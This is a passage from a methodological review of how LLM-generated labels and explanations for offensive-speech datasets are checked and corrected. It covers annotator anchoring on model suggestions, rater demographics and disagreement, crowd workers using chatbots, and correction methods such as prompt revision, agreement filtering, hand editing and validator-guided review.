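*Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people using a language model to label data, reports that participants who saw the model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with one another, than participants who didn't. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that studies which judge suggested labels by agreement between raters may overestimate the labels' quality. They also cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when annotators started from suggestions and more random when they worked alone. A majority vote can remove one rater's random error, but it will usually keep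 an error that all the raters took from the suggestion.

### Studies that found little anchoring

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found that showing annotators a model's labels raised agreement only slightly. They used DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, including "offensive" and "hurtful". Two annotators checked its labels on 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, about 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled from scratch without seeing the model's labels, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore let the annotators see the labels for another 160 texts.

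This is weak evidence against anchoring. The test involved two annotators, and Langner and colleagues don't give the agreement rates for the blind condition. In the scores they published, each annotator agreed with the model slightly more (0.818 and 0.803) than the two agreed with each other (0.791). Anchoring could cause this pattern, but so could a model that usually picks the most common reading. The time saving may not generalize either, since Schroeder and colleagues' annotators were no faster when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels for them.

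*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) also found a minor effect, in a more technical task. Annotators working on FrameNet, a database of the situations that words evoke, edited the output of an automatic system. The share of required elements they annotated fell slightly, to 90.65%, and they saved little time. They also found much to correct in the system's output. FrameNet's detailed written guidelines may make a wrong suggestion easier to recognise than in a judgement about offence.

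Beck and colleagues provide some support for that explanation. They showed 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew every right answer. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. The experiment shows which errors checkers are likely to miss, but it doesn't measure anchoring directly because all the participants saw the AI's supposed suggestions. Deciding whether a remark implies a stereotype is probably more like applying a definition than spotting a wrong digit.

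Their experiment also tested several ways to make people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, and showing three wrong suggestions at the start had no lasting effect. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type the right one for each rejection. This supports the suspicion that the boxes for better answers discouraged some rejections in the COBRACORPUS check. But the extra work also discouraged unnecessary corrections, and overall accuracy was no worse.

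### Expert raters

Experts follow suggestions too, although experience seems to help. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated them again with an AI's figure on the screen. A standard way to measure the pull of such a figure is the weight of advice:

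w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model that avoids some of this ratio's problems, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own initial estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, while more experienced and more self-assured experts relied on it less.

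The experts' estimates became more accurate on average, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent, well-meant advice about half the weight is generally rational. This is sensible for a doctor who wants the best possible estimate, but it is a problem when the expert's job is to check the AI, because an average of the two opinions can't independently test one of them.

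In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what makes experts give up a right answer. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with sources and let them reconsider. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

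Among physicians who were right when the AI was wrong, those who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have thought a source supported the AI because the AI had already persuaded them. The groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is relevant to machine-written explanations because they also give a rater reasons to accept the model's answer.

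Explanations don't reliably help people recognize bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second medical opinions, cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), experts recording details of events used the model's answer at least 40% of the time for every type of detail. That rate alone doesn't measure anchoring, because the model's answers may have been right. The study also had experts do the same work without suggestions, and this comparison is needed to separate useful help from undue influence.

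### Blind first answers

The most direct remedy is for raters to record their own answer before they see the model's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and some still abandoned correct answers, so a blind first answer doesn't prevent anchoring in the final one. But researchers can still use the first answer to measure how good the model is, and the second if they want the benefit of the model's help.

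*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) adopted this order at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing Schroeder and colleagues' results. Annotators decided what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as age group or gender. One person per language labelled the sentences before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection and some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

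The model could still influence the labels in two ways. GPT-4o helped draw up the detailed guidelines that annotators followed, although language experts reviewed and edited its proposals. The review of disagreements also favours the model. Each label is a yes or a no, so if the expert overturns the annotator's answer, the new answer is the model's. Only the random audits can catch errors that the annotator and the model share. Gao and colleagues didn't test how much anchoring their procedure prevented.

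Whether people answer before seeing the model's answer matters less when the aim is to reach a better decision. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. But a dataset check needs a human answer that the model hasn't influenced, and raters can only give one before they see the model's answer.

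### Two-sided explanations, uncertainty and cues

Giving raters arguments for both verdicts seems to remove most of the bias toward either one. When Wang and colleagues showed both short explanations together, average ratings were within 0.02 of those from people who had seen neither, but a significant number of tweets still changed category. Fewer did so with the step-by-step pair, although that pair averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pair. Of the 300 people who received the step-by-step pair, 69 didn't scroll far enough to read all of it. Misclassifications fell further when the researchers excluded those 69 people, some of whom may have read only the first argument, that the tweet was hateful.

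A related method is to tell people why the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. For offensive speech, however, the same model would often have to argue against its own judgement, and GPT-3 defended harmless tweets less convincingly than it argued that tweets were offensive.

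Showing people the model's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words shaded in red. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, and the step scores also made them less likely to check other sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises other experiments in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad.

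Another approach is to point raters to evidence in the text instead of showing them the model's verdict. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw a label from one demographic group of annotators, and their answers counted as correct if they matched the majority of all annotators. They were right 49.8% of the time with only this label, and 48.2% of the time when they also saw an AI model's direct prediction. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when the label came instead with a short list of relevant features of the conversation that it might have missed, written by a model trained for this purpose.

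The test used only 28 conversations. A list of features can also steer a rater towards a verdict. Another set of machine-written cues, from a method that ignored the first label, left accuracy at 48.0%. The choice of cues therefore matters, and Guo and colleagues could train their model to choose good ones only because they already had majority labels from human annotators.

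## Who the raters are and when the human label is in doubt

Measuring an error rate requires a right answer to compare against. For offensive speech, the answer treated as right is usually whatever most raters said, so it depends on who they were and how they understood the question.

### Opinions and rules

Some faults in an annotation are factual. If an explanation says that a remark about women targets men, anyone can see that it is wrong. But it is mainly in extreme cases that people widely agree on whether a remark is offensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people in all eight countries surveyed considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful, but differed strongly over sexually explicit language. Microaggressions, the most common type of offence in COBRACORPUS according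 to GPT-3.5's own labels, are mostly open to dispute.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions. A researcher who wants to know how people react to a remark needs these labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce a content policy, such as Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which ran to 300 pages in 2021.

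When raters who are applying a rule disagree, either someone has misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and researchers can correct the label or improve the rule. If raters are giving opinions, both answers may be valid, and a low kappa may only mean that the question is subjective.

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

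| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, so raters who get only a sentence or two probably fall back on their own views. The high agreement under detailed guidelines means people applied the same rule, which could still be a bad one, though others can read a written rule and dispute it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they used for each label. Most projects lose this information, and without it a researcher can't tell whether a rater misread the post or the rule.

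COBRACORPUS doesn't fit either type well. Zhou and colleagues say that their example prompts and their qualification test for raters probably made both GPT-3.5's explanations and the human judgements prescriptive. But they deliberately set no cutoff between offensive and harmless, and their form asked how likely an explanation was, which sounds like a request for an opinion. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the two types in this way. The 97% acceptance rate is neither the share of explanations that satisfy a stated rule nor an estimate of what the public would accept.

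### The 109 people who checked COBRACORPUS

Zhou and colleagues recruited raters in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. They gave 300 candidates a qualification test, scored their answers and read the explanations they suggested, and 109 passed. This was a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it may also have excluded careful people who disagreed with the researchers about which remarks are offensive. Zhou and colleagues don't report why the other 191 failed or what their politics were.

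Of the 109 raters, 64 described themselves as liberal, 21 as conservative and 24 as neutral. There were 61 men, 46 women and 2 non-binary people, with an average age of 36. Forty identified with a minority group.

Each explanation had only three raters. If they were drawn at random from the pool, liberals would form a majority on 63% of panels and conservatives on 9%, and a quarter of panels would have no minority member. The real shares could be quite different, because crowd workers choose how much work to do and a few often do most of it. Zhou and colleagues don't report which minorities the 40 people belonged to, so a statement about disabled people may well have gone to three raters without a disability.

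Other pools are much narrower. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 annotators, all men from the same country who were trained in machine learning. Most were not native speakers of English. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset, documents the raters' own experience of abuse, which few projects ask about. Of the 16 raters whose answers were recorded, 11 had never been targets of toxic language and two had been targeted extensively. Many of the raters were students of artificial intelligence or computer science.

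### How much identity and beliefs change the label

Maarten Sap, who led the work on Social Bias Frames, later studied the raters themselves. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), he, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearwords but attacked nobody, and five were harmless posts in African American English. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

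For the anti-Black posts, raters' beliefs mattered more than their identity. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive (r = −0.51), which accounts for about a quarter of the variance in ratings. So did participants with more conservative politics (r = −0.37). Black participants rated the posts as only slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5.

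Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but they rated the posts in African American English and the posts with swearwords as more offensive. Adding conservatives to a pool of raters would therefore lower some labels and raise others. The statements in COBRACORPUS mostly concern minorities, so a pool with more conservatives would probably have rejected more of GPT-3.5's verdicts.

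The effects were smaller in a second study that more closely resembled ordinary annotation, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs still gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, but political leaning was not significantly associated with those ratings. The 15 posts in the larger study were hand-picked to represent three clear types, which probably made the differences between raters easier to see.

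Newer work finds that demographic traits explain very little of the disagreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets with many raters per item. (They are a different group from the two led by other researchers named Wang.) They treat one person's judgement as a sum of three parts:

y = c(x) + d(x, z) + e

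Here c(x) is how people in general see text x, d(x, z) is the typical shift for someone with background z, and e is everything particular to that person, including mood and mistakes. No single trait, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same item. The agreement rate for two raters from the same group differed by at most 3.1 percentage points from the rate for two raters from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

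A small shift can still matter for a group's average, because averaging n raters divides the variance of e by n but leaves the group's shift unchanged. If half of all people would call a post offensive, the share among three random raters will typically miss that half by about 29 percentage points. The share among 81 raters, the average number in one of the three datasets, will typically miss it by about 6. Panels of three, like those for COBRACORPUS, are too small to show how a group sees a particular remark.

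*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets with a model that allows for some raters being stricter and some posts being harsher overall. In two datasets, no trait or general attitude of the raters had a clear effect by itself. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so weak effects may exist. The clearer patterns depended on both the rater and the text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women seemed to rate posts with slurs about prostitution as more toxic.

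In a third dataset, the most consistent predictor was whether the rater thought the specific comment should be removed. That question is close to asking about toxicity again, so the result is less informative than it sounds. Splitting one dataset's raters at random into halves with similar backgrounds was more useful. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so two pools can match on age, gender and country and still label the same texts differently.

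Readers therefore can't tell from demographic totals, such as those Zhou and colleagues published, how another pool would have voted. Publishing each rater's answers with their background and a few relevant beliefs would help more. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, lists datasets that already do something like this. One Indonesian collection records raters' religion, disability and presidential vote, and a Google dataset has separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters alongside a general American one.

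### When the human label looks wrong

Human labels can also be plainly wrong. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on HateXplain, a dataset whose posts are labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. The classifier's label differed from the human label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these 597 cases and judged 335 of them problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" insulted people for their identity, some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the line between offensive and hateful was inconsistent.

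The 335 cases are 17% of the test set, but this isn't an error rate for HateXplain because the researchers reviewed only the disagreements. The classifier was trained on labels made in the same way, so it could have reproduced some of the annotators' mistakes, which would be among the 1,325 posts that nobody rechecked. But the reviewers knew that the classifier's prediction differed from every label they saw, which may have made them more likely to judge the labels wrong. Eilertsen and colleagues concede that some of the cases may be legitimate disagreement.

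They also report that accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% without the 335 posts. Most of this rise comes from removing errors from the count, whichever errors they are. A classifier that gets 1,325 of 1,922 posts right is 68.9% accurate, and removing any 335 of its errors raises that to 83.5%. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the reviewers chose the right posts to remove.

Some items in a dataset have no majority label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, selected 3,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which people had answered "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each comment had one to five votes, 7,082 in total, and 379 comments ended in a tie. Wang and Li broke the ties at random, which is fair but makes the reference label random for one comment in eight. Even a model that always picked one of the tied answers would disagree with the reference label on about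 190 of these comments, or 6% of the full set.

The ties also understate the uncertainty, because 739 of the 2,974 comments in Wang and Li's main analysis had only one vote and so could not be tied. Among comments with at least two votes, about 17% were tied.

### Can a model be the standard instead?

Even when human labels are this unreliable, a model is not necessarily a better judge. In 2023, during ChatGPT's first year, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that it outperformed crowd workers on text annotation. Researchers have often cited the result since, but later studies have found that a model's performance depends heavily on the task.

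Green and colleagues cite a review, also from 2023, in which scores varied widely between studies and GPT-4 had more false alarms than missed cases. In their own study, they asked models to sort replies that object to offensive comments into seven types. Trained crowd workers agreed well on one type, replies that attack a comment's content rather than its writer, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. When asked a yes-or-no question about this type, GPT-4 found 74% of the examples, but only 17% of its "yes" answers were correct. It often mistook personal insults for this type.

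GPT-4 also missed coded insults. "Let's go Brandon" is a euphemism for an obscene insult to Joe Biden, but GPT-4 explained that the writer seemed to be cheering for someone called Brandon. Newer models probably interpret this phrase correctly, but the same problem can return with any insult that becomes popular after a model's training ends.

The comparison with 2026 models is closer but still mixed. As the first section described, classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2 did about as well as those trained on the same number of human labels. But Wang and Li also asked three current models whether sentences from news articles were factual, opinionated or a mixture. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the most common answer among five expert annotators 71% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 67% and Qwen3-32B 63%. The experts often disagreed, so no model could have reached 100%, and a mismatch doesn't always mean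 the model was wrong.

Using a model as the standard doesn't remove the raters' biases either. Sap and colleagues found that, for anti-Black posts, toxicity scores from Google's Perspective were closer to the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs. A company that used Perspective as a neutral judge would have adopted those participants' view without knowing it. Models also tend to raise false alarms, as described earlier, and because one model may label an entire dataset, the same bias can affect every label.

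Another objection is that a model gives one answer where people would give several. If 40% of raters find a remark offensive, labeling it "harmless" treats it like a remark that offends nobody. If most of that 40% belong to the group the remark is about, the label leaves out the most relevant opinion. A majority vote among people also hides this disagreement, but researchers can recover it if they keep the individual votes. Averaging ten answers from one model doesn't replace those votes, because all ten come from the same training.

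Asking a model for probabilities instead of a single label recovers some of the lost information. Wang and Li had each model divide its confidence between the possible answers, then measured how far the result was from the split in people's votes. On the hate speech comments, the average distance for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.178 with probabilities and 0.232 with a single label, on a scale where 0 means identical. The other models improved too. On the news sentences, however, higher confidence went with more experts agreeing only when a model called a sentence factual or opinionated. There was no comparable pattern when it called a sentence mixed.

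Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried another approach, describing a rater to nine models and asking how that person would answer. The models predicted individual answers with an average balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on offensive and harmless answers) of 58.7% with no information about the rater, and 58.8% when they were given the rater's background and reasoned about it. The average squared error in the predicted share of raters who found a text offensive did fall, from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that gain may come simply from varying the answers. A model given only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, which pushes its predicted share towards 0% or 100%, while different profiles produce a mixture of answers.

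### Raters who ask a chatbot

Human raters may be using language models to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on such models for writing tasks. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they used them for open-ended questions. The figures are similar but come from different methods and platforms, and people who break a study's rules may not admit it.

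Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the share of workers in the other two studies. It is probably also too low, because many cases go unnoticed. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

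The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues. Twenty-eight mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and 28 mentioned unusually fast answers. Five had used detection software, which is much less accurate on reworded text and even less accurate on text that a person and a model wrote together. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible. The clearest evidence was a worker's admission, which nine researchers had received.

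Thirty-one of the 44 researchers had taken precautions. About two-thirds of these had warned workers not to use AI, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Earlier experiments suggest that such measures reduce AI use but don't end it. After finding suspect answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them, while six kept them without special treatment.

These figures concern written answers. Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings, because a click on "somewhat likely" has no writing style to examine. If 34% of raters also consulted a chatbot about ratings, independently of each other, 27% of three-rater panels would include at least two who did. The majority vote on those panels could then be a chatbot's opinion, even though it would be reported as human verification. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is for ratings of offensive speech, so the 27% is only an illustration.

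### What the work does to raters

Raters have a reason to finish quickly, because reading abuse is stressful, as described earlier. Their pay can also be very low. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Billy Perrigo that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Zhou and colleagues paid their North American raters more than six times as much, although living costs differ.

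Besides keeping workloads small and providing crisis information, Zhou and colleagues had an ethics board review their procedure. The consent form in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* tells annotators that they may withdraw at any time. These measures are sensible and easy to adopt, but Zhou and colleagues don't report whether any rater used the crisis services or how the raters felt afterwards, so it is hard to know how much the measures helped.

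Getting better labels can also mean that the people targeted by abuse have to read more of it. Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women from different backgrounds label posts with slurs against women, and Suvarna and colleagues recruited raters from the groups their posts were about. These raters may recognise insults that others miss, but they are also being paid to read insults about themselves, and collecting six judgements per post exposes six people to each one.

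## How rejected annotations are corrected

When a human check finds wrong annotations, some dataset builders publish the error rate and release the data unchanged. Others rewrite the prompt, drop disputed items, edit items by hand, or have people review the cases that a model is most likely to get wrong. Researchers who need only an overall figure, such as the share of posts that are offensive, can correct that figure without changing the individual labels.

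### Publishing the error rate

Zhou and colleagues did the least to change their data. They print several of the raters' suggested corrections as examples but don't report using any of them in COBRACORPUS or in training, so they seem to have used the check only to measure the data's quality.

Correcting the corpus with the raters' fixes would have made little difference. Raters saw only 567 frames, or 1.7% of the corpus. If 3% of all frames were faulty, the fixes could have repaired about 17 frames and left about 960. Adding them to the prompt might have helped more, because GPT-3.5 could have imitated them in every later explanation.

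### Revising the prompt

A better prompt can improve every annotation at almost no extra cost. Nghiem and Daumé revised HateCOT's prompts until they were satisfied with 20 explanations from each of the eight source datasets. They wanted grammatical, brief and persuasive explanations, and discarded any that were too long, argued for a different label from the human one, or included false or irrelevant facts.

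Nghiem and Daumé don't say how many explanations they discarded, only that explanations rarely contradicted the human label. They probably applied these rules only to the samples they read. Discarding single explanations from the finished data would have broken HateCOT's regular pattern of three per post, unless they replaced each one or dropped the whole post. They describe the explanations as "curated by humans", which suggests a more thorough review than reading 160 of 52,137 explanations.

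Twenty explanations are also too few to show that a prompt works. Even if all 20 are sound, the true share of faulty ones could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Repeated revision makes a clean sample less convincing. Suppose one explanation in ten is faulty whatever the prompt. A sample of 20 will contain no faults 12% of the time, and a researcher who tries five prompts, each on a new sample, has a 48% chance of seeing at least one clean sample. Drawing a fresh, larger sample after the last revision would avoid this problem.

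Discarding explanations that contradict the human label has another drawback. When GPT-3.5's explanation supports a different label, the human label may be wrong, and discarding the explanation removes a sign of that possible error. The MentaLLaMA team had experts review such cases and correct either the label or the explanation, depending on which was wrong.

### Keeping only the items on which raters agree

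Another option is to drop every item on which raters disagree, as Zhou and colleagues did when they cut their counterfactual test to 172 statements. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, did the same before testing whether statistical conclusions still hold when a model replaces human annotators. They took 37 annotation tasks from published datasets, including three on hate speech, and removed the texts on which annotators had disagreed. Agreement then averaged 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, although two tasks about politeness had values of only 0.26 and 0.38. They treated the remaining labels as free of error.

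Dropping items that raters disagree on separates clear cases from doubtful ones less well than one might expect, especially with three raters. The table shows how often three randomly chosen people would all give the same answer.

| Share of people who find a remark offensive | Chance that three raters agree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 86% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 50% | 25% |

A quarter of the most divisive remarks would stay in the data, with labels that depend entirely on which three people happened to rate them. Nearly half of the remarks that 80% of people find offensive would be removed.

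The filter also makes models look better than they are, because the remaining items are easier to judge. A moderator can't skip difficult posts, so an error rate measured on the filtered items will usually understate the error rate in real use. Filtering is more defensible for a test that needs clear right answers than for training data, where a model may need to learn that people disagree about some remarks.

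### Editing by hand

*WANLI* (2022) is an early example of large-scale human editing. The dataset consists of machine-written sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 examples and could label, revise or discard it. The researchers dropped an example if either worker discarded it. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the example, and then chose one of the two versions at random. About 9% of the examples were dropped. Of the 107,885 that remained, 3.54%, or about 3,800, had been revised.

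The low revision rate probably understates how often workers wanted a change, because a revision made by only one worker didn't count. Workers were told to make minimal changes and to discard any example that needed a lot of revision or that someone might find offensive. The rule about offensive examples would not work for a dataset of offensive speech.

Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, used a similar procedure for one step of a hate speech project. They had a version of GPT-3.5 extract the claims from non-hateful forum messages. Two people then compared the results with the originals, made small edits where the extraction was imperfect, and discarded messages that would have needed substantial rewriting. The paper does not give the share of messages edited or discarded, which would have shown how well GPT-3.5 extracted the claims.

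Discarding the hardest cases leaves a dataset with too many texts that the model handled well. Editors start from the model's version, so they are likely to anchor on it, especially when told to change as little as possible. For example, an editor might correct the target group in an explanation but leave in a motive that the model invented.

Editing is also expensive. The statements, contexts and explanations in COBRACORPUS total about 3.8 million words. Reading them once at 240 words a minute, without correcting anything, would take one person about 270 hours. At the $12.80 an hour that Zhou and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3,400, roughly ten times the cost of writing the explanations with GPT-3.5.

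### Sending people the doubtful cases

People can correct more errors per hour if they read only the items that are likely to be wrong. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) tests this on 124,757 conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. Toxic remarks there are rare and often subtle. The paper reports that a large model, Nemotron-3-Super, found only 101 of the 202 toxic conversations in an earlier human-labelled set but raised no false alarms on the 696 harmless ones. So models don't always flag too much, and a method that looked only for false alarms would miss most of the errors here.

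Rahman and colleagues used Ministral, a smaller open-weight model, to label each conversation as toxic or non-toxic. In the same answer, Ministral also scored eight features from 0 to 10, such as escalation, subtle criticism and signs that a dispute had been resolved. They then trained a validator, a small classifier that uses the eight scores to predict whether Ministral's label is wrong. They trained and tested the validator on the earlier set of 898 conversations, always testing it on conversations left out of its training.

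The validator was compared with two common ways of finding doubtful cases. One uses the model's own confidence, and the other uses disagreement with a second model, here Qwen3-14B. The counts in the table are derived from the published precision and recall.

| How the doubtful cases were chosen | Conversations flagged | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 15 | 6 of 42 |
| Disagreement with a second model | 87 | 4 of 78 |
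| Validator | 80 | 54 of 78 |

The number of errors differs because the confidence scores came from a separate prompt, which seems to have produced only about half as many wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues don't discuss this difference, although a more accurate prompt might have reduced the amount of later review. Despite starting with fewer errors, the confidence method would leave 36 after human review, compared with 24 for the validator.

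For the second model, disagreement between the models was a worse guide to errors than chance, since picking 87 conversations at random would have turned up about eight errors. Qwen gave the same wrong answer as Ministral on the other 74 conversations that Ministral got wrong, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a label is right, at least for a task like this.

The validator flagged 1,874 of the 124,757 conversations (1.5%). Two of the researchers reviewed these and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. On the earlier set, about two-thirds of the validator's flags had identified real errors, but here only 9% led to a change. Toxic conversations were much rarer in the new collection, which may explain most of the drop. Anchoring could also have contributed, because the reviewers saw Ministral's label and explanation. They spent about 16 hours in total,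 or roughly half a minute per conversation, which left little time for an independent judgement.

### The errors that nobody flagged

Rahman and colleagues also checked conversations that the validator had not flagged, which many projects don't do. In a sample of 5,000, they found 4 errors among the 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic and 7 among the 200 it had labelled toxic. The sample's overall error rate of 0.22% overstates the rate among all unflagged conversations, because the researchers deliberately oversampled toxic labels, which made up 4% of the sample but only about 0.6% of the unflagged conversations.

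Each error rate should be applied to the group it came from. The approximate group sizes in this table follow from the published total of 129 errors.

| Ministral's label | Unflagged conversations | Error rate in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | about 122,100 | 4/4,800 = 0.083% | about 102 |
| Toxic | about 780 | 7/200 = 3.5% | about 27 |
| Both | 122,883 | | 129 |

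The remaining error rate is 129/122,883, or 0.105%, so Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.90% of the labels in the finished dataset are correct. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because toxic conversations are so rare that labelling every conversation non-toxic would be 99.24% accurate.

Because toxic conversations are rare, the share of them that the dataset labels correctly is a more informative measure. The dataset labels 946 conversations toxic, of which about 27 are probably false alarms, and misses about 102, so it identifies an estimated 90% of toxic conversations. The estimate of missed conversations is based on only four errors, and its 95% confidence interval is about 28 to 260, so the true share could be between 78% and 97%. The human review caught 169 of an estimated 298 errors, or 57%. In an older set of 314 conversations, the validator flagged a similar share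 of Ministral's errors, 10 of 17.

### Using the model as a second annotator

Ocampo and colleagues had people review a much larger share of their data. They wanted to know which claims in messages from a white supremacist forum deserve fact-checking. One expert labelled each of the 1,615 claims as worth checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual. OLMo2-32B, an open-weight model, labelled each claim three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. If the model's label differed from the expert's, or its three answers were all different, a second expert decided.

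The judge saw both labels in random order without knowing which came from the model. This prevents the judge from simply favouring the human, although seeing two suggested answers can still influence the judge's decision. The judge had to settle 754 claims, 47% of the total, and chose the first expert's label for 78% of them and the model's for 18%.

To test the result, the researchers also had three experts label every claim and a fourth settle the 73 on which all three differed. These fully human labels agreed with the model-assisted ones with a kappa of 0.80. The model-assisted method needed 2,369 human judgements, about half the 4,918 needed for the fully human labels.

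The kappa of 0.80 probably overstates how well the method works, because the first expert's labels went into both sets. About 90% of the final model-assisted labels were that expert's original answers, and the same expert cast one of the three votes in the fully human set. A kappa of 0.80 corresponds here to about 87% agreement. If the first expert agreed with the majority as often as the other two did on average, that expert's labels alone would have reached about 82%. The model and the judge may therefore have added only about five percentage points. A direct comparison with the first expert's labels would have shown the actual gain.

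The method also can't correct an error that the first expert and the model share, because the judge never sees it. Of the 73 claims on which the three experts all differed, 20 had never gone to the judge because the model and the first expert agreed on them, even though these claims were among the hardest in the dataset.

Even with a kappa of 0.80, the choice of labels affected whether a result was statistically significant. Ocampo and colleagues tested whether hateful messages with a claim worth checking score higher on OpenAI's moderation tool than other hateful messages. For the tool's hate score, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) was 0.038 with the fully human labels and 0.078 with the model-assisted ones, so only the first was below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect size barely changed, from 0.154 to 0.133, so the two results don't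 really conflict, but a researcher's conclusion could easily have depended on which set of labels they had.

### Correcting a total from a random sample

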